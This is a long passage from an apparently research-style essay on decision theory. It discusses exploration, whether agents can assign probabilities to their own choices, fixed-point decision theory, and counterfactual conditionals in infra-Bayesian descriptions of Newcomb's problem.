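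The usual fix is exploration. The agent chooses a small number ε and takes any action whose probability falls below it. The trader then loses money on its mistake from time to time, so the false price can't last. Exploration is also diagonalisation with a sharp cutoff, since an action just below ε is taken automatically but gets no bonus once its probability is just above ε. Under the 1-update, the bonus shrinks steadily as the probability rises, and a bad enough outcome can outweigh it once the probability is no longer tiny.

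Any amount of exploration prevents division by zero, but solving the cosmic ray problem requires more. Suppose a ray causes a right turn with probability 0.001, and the agent explores by going right with probability *e*, for a utility of 0.5. The expected utility conditional on going right is 0.5*e*/(*e* + 0.001). Because accidental right turns lower this average, it exceeds 0.4 only if *e* is above 0.004, so the agent must explore more than four times as often as rays turn it right. Exploration is unacceptable when a single trial would be catastrophic, as with a nuclear launch.

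*An environment for studying counterfactuals* calls exploration "a hack" and holds that good decisions shouldn't depend on a trembling hand. Exploring can also teach the agent the wrong lesson, as in the Troll Bridge problem, which *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* considers the main remaining worry for evidential decision theory. In this problem, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason. Crossing as an experiment is a bad reason, so an agent that learns from its experiments will conclude that crossing is dangerous, even though crossing for a good reason would be safe.

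Exploration can also hide the benefit of being predictable. Suppose an agent chooses between 5 and 10, and its utility is its choice plus 100 times the probability a predictor assigns to it choosing 5, all divided by 1,000. Always choosing 5 yields 0.105 if the predictor is certain of it, and always choosing 10 yields 0.01 if the predictor is certain of that. But if the predictor has only the information available to the agent's own logical inductor, it can't tell when the agent is about to explore. The forecast is already fixed each time the agent chooses, so choosing 10 yields 0.005 more than choosing 5. The agent therefore learns to choose 10 nearly every time and gets about a tenth of the utility it could have had. A credal set generated by certainty of "always 5, as predicted" and certainty of "always 10, as predicted" gives the values 0.105 and 0.01 directly, so the agent chooses 5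 without exploring.

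## Whether an agent should assign probabilities to its own choices

An agent whose description contains no forecast of its own choice can't be trapped by such a forecast or tempted to defy it. Since the 1970s, some philosophers have argued that none of us can rationally assign probabilities to our options while we are deciding among them. Others see no reason why we may assign a probability to a neighbour's dinner order but not to our own. Both sides usually take a probability to be a single number. A third position is to use a credal set that satisfies the fixed-point equation and leaves every policy open. Such a set gives each policy every probability from 0 to 1.

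### Whether the probabilities do any work

In 1976 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed that a model of a decision must not include probabilities for the acts the agent is choosing between. Spohn defends this principle in *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, mainly by appeal to parsimony. An agent that can take any of its options needs to know how good each one is, but doesn't need to know how likely it is to take it. This holds even in evidential decision theory. For example, in Newcomb's problem, ordinary conditioning values one-boxing at 0.8 whether the agent thinks it is 1% or 99% likely to one-box.

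Spohn says he has never seen a decision rule that uses the probabilities an agent assigns to its own choices. The 1-update is such a rule, since the value it gives a policy depends on how likely the policy is. But it supports his advice against assigning these probabilities, because this dependence makes an agent that is 90% sure of one-boxing take both boxes.

Spohn's principle covers only the acts the agent is now choosing between, so we can still predict what we will order next Tuesday by predicting the situation we will be in. He also sets aside weakness of will, attempts that may fail and deliberate randomising. He adds that an agent who has found the best act can easily predict taking it, but that this prediction follows from the decision and contributes nothing to it. His argument therefore gives us a reason to leave act probabilities out of the model, but it doesn't show that an agent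 who has them is irrational, because a decision rule could ignore them.

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) develops a model that assigns no probabilities to the agent's own choices. It has a separate distribution over events for each course of action, instead of one distribution over acts and events together. This is a first-person description in which every belief is a single distribution. The model also can't represent any causes of the act, because that would require the probability of the act given different values of the cause.

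An outside observer can assign probabilities to the agent's choices. In the observer's third-person view, the agent's beliefs and desires cause the act and may even determine it. To get the agent's first-person view, we delete every causal link that leads into the act. Spohn thinks this makes free will compatible with determinism, since the act is uncaused in the first-person view and caused in the third-person view, and neither view is more basic.

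Deleting causal links doesn't give the same result as conditioning. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem a full box is worth 0.8 and the other box 0.1, and an observer thinks the agent is 70% likely to one-box and the box is therefore 70% likely to be full. After the deletion, the probability of a full box remains 0.7 for either act, so one-boxing is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and two-boxing is worth 0.66. Conditioning on the act gives 0.8 for one-boxing and 0.1 for two-boxing. So two people can agree to leave act probabilities out of the agent's model and still disagree about how many boxes to take.

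Spohn had defended two-boxing in Newcomb's problem since 1976, but in 2012 he switched to one-boxing. He proposed treating the agent's decision as separate from the act and as a cause of both the act and the prediction. On this account, deciding to take only the opaque box affects what is in it. He admits that the weak point is timing, because the agent must have been committed to one-boxing before it heard about the boxes.

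### Whether anything is left to choose

Isaac Levi gave the view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek, 2016) reconstructs one of his arguments, which starts with an agent that assigns probabilities to its options. Levi claims that such an agent must be certain it will choose rationally, so if one-boxing is the rational choice, the agent must give two-boxing a probability of zero. But Levi counts an option as available only if the agent's beliefs leave it open. Two-boxing is then unavailable, and a rule to choose the best available option has nothing to rule out. Levi concludes that if such rules are to rule out any options, the agent cannot have assigned the probabilities.

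Hájek rejects several of these steps. A rational agent rarely has enough evidence to be certain of its own rationality, and it may stop being rational before it chooses. Even if it is certain that it will choose rationally, it may not yet know which option is rational, since it deliberates to find that out. A diner who is certain of ordering red wine can also still order white.

Levi's argument depends on his definition of an available option, and I think Hájek is right that being able to do something doesn't require believing that one might. But a diner who wants to check the decision to order red must know what white would be worth. If the diner can get this value only from a distribution that gives white zero probability, ordinary conditioning leaves it undefined and the 1-update gives the maximum. So Levi's argument doesn't rule out an agent's forecasts of its own choices, but it suggests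 that the agent should keep the values of its options separate from those forecasts.

### Betting on one's own act

Levi's other argument assumes that a probability is a fair betting rate. If I think rain is 70% likely, I should be willing to pay up to 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains. Suppose an agent is choosing between option A, worth $10 to it, and option B, worth $9, and someone offers it bets on which option it will choose.

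The agent will pay up to 50 cents for a bet that returns 50 cents if it takes A, because it can make sure of winning by doing what it already prefers. Its betting rate for A is therefore 1. It will pay nothing for the same bet on B, because it would have to give up $1 in value to win 50 cents, so its rate for B is 0. But it will pay up to $1 for a bet on B that returns $2, a rate of 0.5, and up to $4 for one that returns $5, a rate of 0.8. These rates depend on the size of the bet and on how much better A is than B, and none measures how likely the agent thinks it is to choose B.

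This is a problem only if a probability is just a betting rate. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, find that deliberation does crowd out prediction under Frank Ramsey's operational definition of probability, but that the definition can trivially be extended to avoid this. Without the operational definition, the example shows only that a bet on one's own act can change the act.

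The rates are also 1 and 0 only because the agent already knows that A is better. Suppose it still has an hour of calculation ahead, and the bet pays one cent, too little to affect the choice unless the options are almost equal. The fair price then depends on how likely the agent thinks the calculation is to favour A, and 0.7 cents could be sensible. So the betting argument works for an agent that has finished comparing its options, but the thesis is about agents that haven't.

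### Gaps in an agent's beliefs

Suppose that deliberation crowds out prediction, and that at noon I think there is a 50% chance that I will have red wine tonight. When I start to deliberate at seven, the probability disappears, and when I decide, it comes back. Hájek objects that neither change is a response to evidence. Wlodek Rabinowicz had raised a similar objection in 2002.

An agent that can't assign probabilities to its own choices may also be unable to assign them to events that depend on those choices. In one of Hájek's examples, a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to her worrying either. Hájek also thinks we can obviously compare how likely our own options are while deliberating. A diner can judge that ordering red wine is more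 likely than ordering red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than ordering a shot of petrol. Someone torn between two job offers will naturally become more confident of accepting one if its salary rises by $10,000.

A credal set avoids some of these problems. The probability that the holidaymaker's wife will worry can be anywhere from 0 to 1, which is uninformative but isn't a gap. Every distribution in the set also makes red wine at least as likely as red wine with port. But the set can't make petrol unlikely without excluding it altogether. And if the set satisfies the fixed-point equation and the agent's policy determines whether it goes on holiday at all, then by Proposition 3 the highest probability of going can't be 0.9. The distributions that generate the set each give that event probability 0 or 1, so its highest probability is 0 or 1.

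Hájek also compares a free ticket that pays $1 million if some event happens with a ticket that pays nothing. If the event's probability is undefined, so is the first ticket's expected value, yet we should clearly take that ticket. With a credal set that gives the event every probability from 0 to 1, both tickets have a worst-case expected value of $0. The worst-case rule then allows the agent to take the better ticket but doesn't require it.

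Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps are normal whenever updating takes time. They imagine that Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learned something new, and she is still thinking it over. Saying that she is 75% confident would now be misleading, but she doesn't have a new probability yet. Liu and Price don't mind if we call the old figure a probability because it is still stored in her memory, as long as we recognise that it no longer guides her.

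This seems a good answer to the complaint that gaps are intolerable. But it doesn't show that deliberation must produce gaps, since a faster thinker would have shorter ones. Liu and Price accept that they need a further argument. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) also accepts Hájek's diagnosis of some of the arguments, but objects that he misses the most plausible version of the view and the best case for it.

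### Deciding instead of predicting

Hájek argues that an agent should be better than anyone else at predicting its own choices. It has all the public evidence, such as its past behavior, and it can also notice which way it is leaning. He draws on Jim Joyce's 2002 argument that an agent's own volition is evidence that overrides what onlookers know. It would be odd if onlookers could assign probabilities to the choice but the agent, who is better informed, could not.

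Liu and Price answer this with an idea from Richard Moran. If someone asks whether I believe it will rain, I normally think about the weather, not my psychology. Similarly, if someone asks what I am about to do, I think about what to do. In their example, a guest keeps saying that he expects to order toast the next morning and then doesn't order it. His landlady finally asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it. While he is still deciding, the second question only repeats the first. He can know what he will do, but he learns this by deciding, and he can't treat it as a question of evidence at the same time.

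This argument relies on defining the agent as whatever takes responsibility for the answer. A phone in the guest's pocket might predict his order very well, but it isn't responsible for what he orders. Liu and Price accept that the thesis fails if we count the guest and the phone together as one "extended agent". It would also fail for a machine with one component that forecasts and another that chooses, if we count both components as the agent. So the argument doesn't rule out such a machine forecasting its choice, but it suggests that the choosing component shouldn't use the forecast instead of comparing the options.

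Joyce agrees with this much. He models deliberation as a series of partly formed intentions, which he treats as beliefs about what one will do. But he holds that it is always a mistake to conclude that one should do something because one is likely, or unlikely, to do it. Liu and Price conclude that Joyce's dispute with Levi is largely about words.

Price later suggested that an agent may have probabilities for its options as long as they are "muted", meaning they don't guide the decision. Hájek wonders what is left of a probability that has lost its usual function. One answer is that the agent can still use it for other purposes. If I expect to take the train, I can tell a friend when to meet me, even though that expectation gives me no reason to take the train. An infra-Bayesian agent could do the same by storing its forecast separately from the D it uses to choose.

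### Forecasts that the agent can upset

Appel has a different reason for leaving the choice uncertain. An agent that can read its own forecast can start from the result of the forecaster's computation and compute further. If it also has an incentive to prove the forecast wrong, it behaves like an opponent with more computing power than the forecaster. Infra-Bayesianism uses credal sets for such opponents, so Appel concludes that the forecasting part of an agent should use them for the agent's choice too.

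This can happen in Newcomb's problem. Under the 1-update, an agent with a single forecast takes one box if it forecasts one-boxing with probability below 9/11, and both boxes if the probability is above 9/11. If the forecast is 90%, the agent takes both boxes, so the correct forecast was zero. But if the forecast is zero, the agent takes one box, so the correct forecast was 100%. Any forecast other than 9/11 is therefore wrong. At 9/11 the two options are tied, so the forecast is right only if the agent happens to break ties by one-boxing with probability 9/11.

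*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) makes the related claim that if an agent is free to choose between its options, its choice can't always be predicted, even with full information about the agent and its situation and even if the agent doesn't decide at random. Appel's agent fits this description when its situation includes the forecast.

The weak point in Appel's argument is the agent's incentive to upset the forecast. That incentive comes from the 1-update, since being able to upset a forecast gives an agent no reason to do it. If the credal set is instead generated by "one box, full" and "both boxes, empty", the agent has no such incentive, and anyone who knows its decision rule can predict that it will take one box. Appel's argument therefore supports leaving the forecast out of D, but doing so makes the agent easy to predict.

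Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, questions whether the usual reasons for having probabilities apply to one's own choices. He pictures the world as a network in which some facts affect the agent, some depend on it, and the rest do neither. The agent has already observed the facts that affect it, so it doesn't need probabilities for them. For the facts that neither affect it nor depend on it, Bayesian probability is the right tool, because any other way of assigning degrees of belief has an alternative that predicts better in every possible world. But this justification assumes that the facts stay the same whatever the agent believes, which may not be true of those that depend on the agent.

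His example is the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence." It is true if I give it a probability of 0.49 and false if I give it 0.5. Suppose my penalty is the squared difference between my probability and the truth value, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. The penalty is then about 0.26 for 0.49 and 0.25 for 0.5. I can't do better than 0.5, yet once I have settled on it, I can see that the sentence is false and that I should have said zero.

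Spohn and Garrabrant both treat the agent's own choices differently from other events, but for different reasons. Spohn argues that probabilities for them are useless in deciding, while Garrabrant argues that the standard defence of probability doesn't cover them. Garrabrant's argument also allows more exceptions. Whether I carry an umbrella depends on my choice, but it may not depend on how likely I think I am to carry one. In that case, a probability for it is as well justified as any other. Even when belief does affect the outcome, the lack of the usual defence doesn't show that probabilities are harmful.

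### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

Fixed-point decision theory (FixDT) takes the opposite approach and lets the agent act by assigning probabilities to its own choices. Abram Demski wrote up the theory and gives Garrabrant the most credit for its ideas. It is meant for cases where belief affects what happens, as when a news report that a bank is failing starts a run on the bank.

In FixDT, the agent starts with a function *b* in place of a single distribution. If the agent adopts the probability distribution *p*, then *b*(*p*) is what it thinks will actually happen. An ordinary prior is the special case in which *b* returns the same distribution whatever *p* is. The agent then chooses *p* under two constraints:

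- *Epistemic constraint.* The belief must not refute itself, so *b*(*p*) = *p*.
- *Instrumental constraint.* Among the beliefs that pass, the agent adopts the one with the highest expected utility.

Demski requires *b* to be continuous, which guarantees that at least one belief is a fixed point. Without continuity there may be none, as with Garrabrant's sentence, where the function jumps from 1 to 0 at a probability of one half.

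In FixDT, part of the world, such as a motor, responds to the agent's probabilities, and the agent moves the motor by adopting a belief about it. The theory therefore doesn't need a separate list of actions. The agent exercises control through the act probabilities that Spohn removes from the model.

For an example with two fixed points, suppose a robot faces Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and let *p* now be the single probability it assigns to one-boxing. Its arm takes only the opaque box if two relays both fire, and otherwise takes both boxes. Each relay fires independently with probability *p*, so the robot one-boxes with probability *b*(*p*) = *p*². A belief of 0.5 would be wrong, because the robot would then one-box only 25% of the time. The fixed points are the solutions of *p*² = *p*, which are 0 and 1. At 0 the robot is sure that it will take both boxes and find the opaque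 one empty, which is worth 0.1. At 1 it is sure that it will take one full box, which is worth 0.8. It therefore adopts the belief that it will one-box, which makes both relays fire and the belief true.

These fixed points are not the same as the solutions of Appel's equation. His equation holds when a description D is unchanged by translation into a first-person description and back, regardless of how the world responds to belief. The distribution that puts all its probability on "one box, empty" satisfies his equation but fails the epistemic constraint, because a robot that is certain of one-boxing finds the box full. Conversely, if a single relay controlled the arm, *b*(*p*) would equal *p* and every probability would satisfy the epistemic constraint, including 0.5, but a single distribution with 50% on each policy fails Appel's equation.

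The two theories also use their fixed points at different stages. An infra-Bayesian agent can have one D that contains both "one box, full" and "both boxes, empty", and compares the two policies after it has D. For the FixDT robot, the same two certainties are alternative beliefs, and the robot makes its decision by choosing between them.

FixDT succeeds here only because *b* is correct, and Demski is pessimistic about whether an agent could learn *b*. Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.99 that it will one-box and, instead of searching for the best fixed point, keeps revising that belief to match how often it actually one-boxes. Its belief falls to 0.98, then to 0.96, and after ten revisions it is below one in ten thousand. These revisions move beliefs away from the good fixed point, even when they start near it, and toward the bad one.

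A search can also fail. Suppose the robot gives half its weight to the correct hypothesis and half to a false one, under which it one-boxes with probability *p*/2. The combined function is *p*²/2 + *p*/4, and its only fixed point between 0 and 1 is 0. The robot therefore takes both boxes every time and finds the opaque one empty. Both hypotheses predict this outcome, so nothing the robot observes will reduce the weight of the false one.

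## Whether the results are counterfactual conditionals

Appel read the fixed-point equation as requiring D to look like a system of counterfactuals. Philosophers call sentences such as "if this glass had dropped, it would have broken" counterfactuals, and since the 1960s they and linguists have studied which inferences such sentences allow. The conditionals we can extract from D follow some of these patterns of inference but not others. Even where they have the right form, they may be false.

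### Nearest worlds

The most popular account of counterfactuals among philosophers goes back to Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973). To find out what would have happened if a glass had dropped, we consider the possible worlds where it drops but as little else as possible differs from the actual world, so we ignore worlds where the glass has also been made unbreakable. "If A, then C" is true when C holds in all the nearest worlds where A holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the conditional is also trivially true when A holds in no world that counts as possible.

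According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals*, Stalnaker held that there is always a single nearest world where A is true, and Lewis denied it. If Stalnaker is right, C is either true or false in that world, so either "if A, then C" or "if A, then not C" must be true. This principle is called *conditional excluded middle*. If a coin is never tossed, Lewis can say that the worlds where it lands heads and the worlds where it lands tails are equally near, so it is false that the coin would have landed heads if tossed and also false that it would have landed tails.

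An older account treats counterfactuals as *strict conditionals*, which are true only if C holds in every possible world where A holds, near or far. The usual objection is that a true strict conditional stays true whatever we add to A, but adding a detail to A can make a true counterfactual false. "If I were an Olympic athlete, I would have won the race" may be true even though I would have lost if I were an Olympic athlete with a broken leg. Defenders of the strict account reply that mentioning the broken leg changes which worlds we count as possible.

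### Conditionals in decision theory

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, built a decision theory on such conditionals. For each act, the agent asks what would happen if it performed that act. If V(O) is the value of an outcome O, the expected utility of an act A is

U(A) = the sum over all outcomes O of P(if A were done, O would result) × V(O).

Evidential decision theory uses P(O given A) instead.

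The formula works only if there is a definite fact about what each act would lead to. Gallow illustrates this in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* with an offer to sell you a $1 bet on a coin toss for $100. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" both have probability zero, so the formula values this terrible bet at zero, the same as declining it. Lewis therefore required only that each act have a definite chance distribution over what would follow. He called a complete list of these distributions, one for each act, a dependency hypothesis. James Joyce required even less. He thinks that if you had one more child than you ever will, there is no fact about the chance that this child would become a dentist.

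A first-person description that assigns one distribution to each policy has the form of a Lewis dependency hypothesis, with policies in place of acts. If it assigns a credal set to each policy instead, it allows for cases like Joyce's dentist. Joyce's agent still settles on a single probability within certain limits, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent keeps the whole set and chooses by the worst case.

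### What "if" means in a third-person description

We can read a conditional off a credal set D by using the 1-update. Take a utility function that is 1 if C holds and 0 if it doesn't. Updating on A replaces its value with 1 wherever A is false, so it is now 0 only where A is true and C is false. This gives

value of "if A, then C" = the lowest probability that any distribution in D gives to "not A, or C".

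Logicians call "not A, or C" the *material conditional*. The value is 1 exactly when no distribution in D gives A without C a positive probability. This condition is a strict conditional whose possible worlds are those that some distribution in D allows.

The simplest check is "if I adopt π, then I follow π". Its value is 1 for every D, because it amounts to "not π, or π", which can't be false.

The material conditional has a bad reputation as a guide to action because it is true whenever its first half is false. This misled the agent in the five-and-ten problem. It also makes launching nuclear weapons attractive under the 1-update to an agent that is 99.9% sure it won't launch them. Read as a material conditional, "if I launch, all is well" means "I don't launch, or all is well", which has a probability of at least 0.999 even if every launch is a disaster.

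The problem disappears if D satisfies the fixed-point equation and contains, for every policy, a distribution certain of it. The value of "if π, then C" is then the lowest probability of C among the distributions certain of π, so it is not higher just because π is unlikely. *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* argues against the common view that deliberation needs counterfactuals. D gives the paper's position some support, provided every option remains open.

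Conditional excluded middle fails. Suppose that, among the distributions that assign probability 1 to one-boxing, the probability that the opaque box is full ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. A conditional's value is the lowest probability its consequent has in any of these distributions, so "if I take one box, it is full" and "if I take one box, it is empty" each have a value of 0.3. These values add up to only 0.6 because the two lowest probabilities come from different distributions. With a single distribution for each policy, the values would add up to 1, though neither conditional need be certain.

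One objection to strict conditionals doesn't apply to D, because D can take values between 0 and 1. If nobody tosses a fair coin, it seems 50% likely that it would have landed heads if tossed. A strict conditional is false in this case, because tossing the coin doesn't guarantee heads. But if D gives the coin an even chance of landing heads under the policy of tossing it, "if I toss it, it lands heads" has a value of 0.5.

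### Either of two policies

Suppose an agent asks what would follow if it adopted either π or π′, without specifying which. The next result follows from the definitions.

**Proposition 4.** If D satisfies the fixed-point equation, then the value of a utility function f given "π or π′" is the lower of its value given π and its value given π′.

*Proof.* Let g equal f wherever the policy is π or π′ and equal 1 everywhere else, so that D(g) is the value given "π or π′". By the equation, D(g) is the minimum, over all policies, of the value we get after updating g on that policy. Updating g on π gives the same function as updating f on π, and likewise for π′. Updating g on any other policy gives the constant 1, whose value is 1. So the minimum depends only on the values for π and π′.

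Half of this result doesn't need the equation. The function g is never higher than f updated on π or f updated on π′, so by monotonicity the value given "π or π′" can't exceed either separate value. If "π or π′" guarantees at least 0.6, so does each policy alone. Linguists call this inference *simplification of disjunctive antecedents*. It lets us infer from "if the left or the right switch were up, the light would be on" that either switch would be enough.

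The equation contributes the other half, that joining two policies with "or" never gives a value below the lower of their two values. The 50–50 forecast of Newcomb's problem violates this, because its updated values are 0.9 for one-boxing and 0.55 for two-boxing, but its value for "one box or both" is 0.45. The rule in Proposition 4 also implies the equation, so for policies, Appel's equation amounts to a rule for "or". "I adopt some policy or other" excludes nothing, so its value is D(f). If the rule holds for that antecedent, D(f) is the minimum of the updated values over all policies, which is the fixed-point equation.

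Simplification fails in nearest-world semantics. The philosophers Thomas McKay and Peter van Inwagen gave the standard counterexample in 1977. Suppose Spain wanted to stay neutral in the Second World War but would rather have joined the Axis than the Allies. "If Spain had joined the Allies or the Axis, it would have joined the Axis" then seems true, because Spain is on the Axis side in the nearest worlds where it fights. Simplification would give "if Spain had joined the Allies, it would have joined the Axis", which is absurd.

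If D leaves both of Spain's policies open, the first of these sentences has a value of 0, since that is its value given the policy of joining the Allies. So the absurd conclusion doesn't follow from anything D supports. The first sentence forecasts which side Spain would have picked, and a D that leaves every policy open includes no such forecast. An agent that ranked its own policies by nearness would be predicting its choice while making it. I think D therefore works better without nearness for this purpose, whatever turns out to be right about English, which is still an open question. Lassiter (2018), in *Complex sentential operators refute unrestricted Simplification of Disjunctive Antecedents*, argues that the inference can't hold in general.

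Lewis's logic has neither simplification nor conditional excluded middle. D has the first without the second, and it could hardly have both. Cariani and Goldstein, in *Homogenous Alternative Semantics*, call the two principles "nearly incompatible". Suppose "if A, then C" is true. A is equivalent to "A and C, or A and not C", so simplification gives "if A and not C, then C". If instead "if A, then not C" is true, the same step gives "if A and C, then not C". Conditional excluded middle says that one of the two original conditionals is true for every A and C, so one of these absurd results always follows. Cariani and Goldstein do find a theory that keeps both principles, but such arguments leave little room for one.

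### What is lost without nearness

Doing without nearness also avoids a long dispute about what makes one world nearer than another. In 1975 Kit Fine objected that "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" seems true, although a world where a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war. Lewis replied by ranking the factors that determine nearness, placing the avoidance of even small violations of natural law above general resemblance in later events. Critics found counterexamples to the ranking too. D requires no ranking, because whoever specifies D decides directly whether pressing the button leads to war.

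But without nearness, D evaluates single actions badly. Suppose an agent can accept or decline a job on Monday and, if it accepts, can turn up or stay at home on Tuesday. Accepting and turning up is worth 0.8, accepting and staying at home is worth 0.1, and declining is worth 0.5. "I accept" covers both accepting policies, so by Proposition 4 its value is 0.1. An agent that compared Monday's two actions would decline the job, even though the best policy is to accept and turn up. In nearest-world semantics, we would ask what the agent would most likely do on Tuesday. D doesn't determine that, so the antecedents have to be whole policies. The agent loses nothing by comparing only whole policies, as long as it can rely on itself to carry out the one it chooses.

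D also doesn't determine the answers to some questions about the past. In an example from Sidney Morgenbesser, you decline to bet on heads and the coin lands heads. It seems that if you had bet, you would have won. But one machine might toss the coin in the same way whether or not you bet, while another might make a different toss if you bet, with an independent result. After you decline and see heads, it's certain that you would have won with the first machine, but only 50% likely with the second. Yet with both machines, the policies of betting and declining each lead to heads half the time, so the machines have the same first-person description and therefore the same D.

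This is because each world in D contains only one policy, and nothing in D connects what happens under one policy with what happens under another. A structural equation model, which specifies how each variable depends on the others, can represent the difference between the machines. You don't need to represent that difference to decide whether to bet, because betting has the same prospects with either machine. So D can supply the counterfactuals an agent needs before it chooses, but not always the ones we use afterwards, when we regret a choice or blame someone for it.

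### Two descriptions of Newcomb's problem

By Theorem 2, every admissible first-person description produces a D that satisfies the equation. Descriptions that disagree about what would follow from a policy can therefore both pass. Here are two for Newcomb's problem, with the utilities used before:

| Description | If the agent takes one box | If the agent takes both | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
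|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | The box is full | The opaque box is empty | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Causal | 50% full, 50% empty | 50% full, 50% empty | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In the causal description, the content of the opaque box doesn't depend on the agent's policy. One-boxing is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and two-boxing is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The corresponding D is the credal set generated by two distributions, one certain of one-boxing and the other certain of two-boxing. By Proposition 3 it satisfies the equation, and it leaves both policies open. The evidential D also satisfies the equation and leaves both policies open, but an agent with the evidential description takes one box, while an agent with the causal description takes both.

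The two rows of the table correspond to two ways of hearing an ordinary sentence. Suppose you took both boxes and got $1,000. Gallow points out that many people can hear it as true that if you had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and you would have been a millionaire. They can also hear it as true that the predictor would still have expected you to take both, so you would have got nothing. On the first reading, you reason back from the act to what must have come before it, which philosophers call *backtracking*. Causal decision theorists need the second reading. *Two-boxing is irrational* doubts that English requires the second reading but allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate it for their conditional. Kevin Dorst argues that a decision theory based on counterfactuals may be much closer to evidential decision theory than it first appears.

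In a 1981 passage quoted in Fusco's *Decision and Tenable Conditionals* (2024), Lewis wrote that one-boxers are convinced by indicative conditionals ("if I take one box, I will be a millionaire") and two-boxers by counterfactual ones. Stalnaker's thesis equates the probability of an indicative conditional with the conditional probability of its second half given its first, and evidential decision theory uses these conditional probabilities to evaluate acts. The conditionals in D can agree with either kind.

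Other formats leave the same question open. Spohn draws two causal diagrams of Newcomb's problem that differ by one arrow, from the agent's act to the prediction. Both are proper diagrams. Spohn thinks nobody would dispute that one-boxing is rational if the diagram with the arrow is adequate, so the dispute is about whether it is adequate. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, similarly says that decision theories disagree about what an agent should hold fixed when it evaluates its options. The equation does not specify what to hold fixed.

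However, a third-person description may not be entirely neutral. D is supposed to be a belief about whole worlds, and a bystander could use it to price bets. Suppose a bet returns $100 if the predictor makes a mistake. In the causal D, the predictor is wrong half the time whichever policy the agent has, so the bystander would pay $50 for a bet that can never win against a perfect predictor. Only the evidential D excludes mistaken predictions, satisfies the equation and leaves both policies open.

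A causal decision theorist can reply that the mistakes concern only the policy the agent doesn't adopt, and so were never meant as forecasts. But D doesn't mark which policy the agent adopts, so the same distributions have to serve both as beliefs about what may happen and as accounts of what would happen otherwise. Causal decision theorists want to keep these apart, so they need an accurate description for forecasting and a separate first-person description for choosing. The equation still holds for the D built from the first-person description, but that D is no longer a belief about the actual world.

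### Whether the form is enough

One could conclude that Appel's condition guarantees only the form of counterfactuals. If a description satisfies the condition and leaves every policy open, it has an answer for each policy, keeps forecasts of the agent's choice out of those answers, and handles "or" consistently. But the content of the answers comes from whoever specified the description.

A more ambitious reading is that the form is enough. On this view, the conditionals in D are part of the hypothesis, so it is a mistake to look for further facts that make them true. Lewis similarly puts the counterfactuals into dependency hypotheses and gives a formula for choosing based on the agent's probabilities for those hypotheses. Nobody complains that his formula doesn't pick out the right hypothesis, and the laws of probability don't determine which prior is correct either. Once D is given, an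 agent has everything it needs to choose a policy.

The comparison with ordinary hypotheses is weak, though. A weather forecaster with the wrong hypothesis about rain will usually find out from the weather, but an agent that wrongly expects the opaque box to be empty whatever it does will keep taking both boxes and never discover its mistake. So even if the conditionals are just parts of hypotheses, the agent still has to learn which hypotheses to use, because some lead to much better choices than others that fit its experience equally well.

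I therefore think the modest reading is right about what the theorem establishes. The ambitious one is right only about an agent that already has the correct hypothesis. Nelson Goodman ran into a similar difficulty in 1947 when he proposed that a counterfactual is true if its second half follows from the first together with suitable facts and laws. To infer that a match would have lit if someone had struck it, we assume that it would still have been dry. Goodman found no way to say which facts we may keep without relying on other counterfactuals. In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding fact is what the predictor put in the box, and someone has to decide whether to keep that fact before applying the equation.

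## Descriptions that record less than the whole policy

Every D so far has paired each history with the agent's complete policy, which makes D enormous. Over ten days, the umbrella-carrying agent has about a million possible histories but 2^1023 policies. Nobody observes a whole policy either, only what the agent does in the situations it meets. A D that covers histories alone would be simpler, and it is enough for many problems with predictors.

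Appel sorts first-person descriptions into three classes according to what D has to record. In an *acausal* description, outcomes may depend on the whole policy in any way, so D has to include the policy. Every description that meets the five conditions is acausal. In a *pseudocausal* description, the policy matters only because its actions rule out some histories, so D needs only histories. In a *causal* description, D can consist of environments that respond to actions as the agent takes them. Every causal description is also pseudocausal.

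### Updating on what a policy could have produced

If D covers only histories, it contains no event "my policy is π" for the agent to update on. The nearest substitute is "π could have produced this history", which is true if every action in the history is the one π prescribes at that point. Let H(π) be the set of these histories, and let U_H(π) be the function that equals the utility function U on H(π) and 1 on all other histories. Then

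Θ(π)(U) = D(U_H(π)).

To get from Θ to D, we combine Θ with total uncertainty over policies, as before, and then drop the policy:

D(U) = the minimum over all policies π of Θ(π)(U).

By Appel's Theorem 3, the two formats match when D satisfies

D(U) = the minimum over all policies π of D(U_H(π)).

This is the earlier fixed-point equation with the new event in place of "my policy is π".

For credal sets and finitely many policies, almost the same proof as for Proposition 3 shows that D satisfies the new equation if and only if it is the closed convex hull of distributions that each give probability 1 to the histories of some policy. But one distribution can now fit several policies. If the first day is certain to be sunny, a distribution under which the agent carries its umbrella on both days fits both "always carry" and "carry on the first day, and on the second only if the first was sunny".

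The agent has less incentive to defy a forecast that records histories instead of policies, because different policies can share histories. Suppose D is a single distribution under which the agent always carries its umbrella and the chance of rain is one half each day. Another policy differs from "always carry" only on the tenth morning, if it has rained on all nine days before. If D records policies, it gives this policy probability zero, so the policy's value is 1. If D records histories, the policy contradicts D only when it rains nine days in a row, which has probability 1/512. Its value is then at most 1/512 higher than the value of always carrying.

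### When a wrong prediction does no harm

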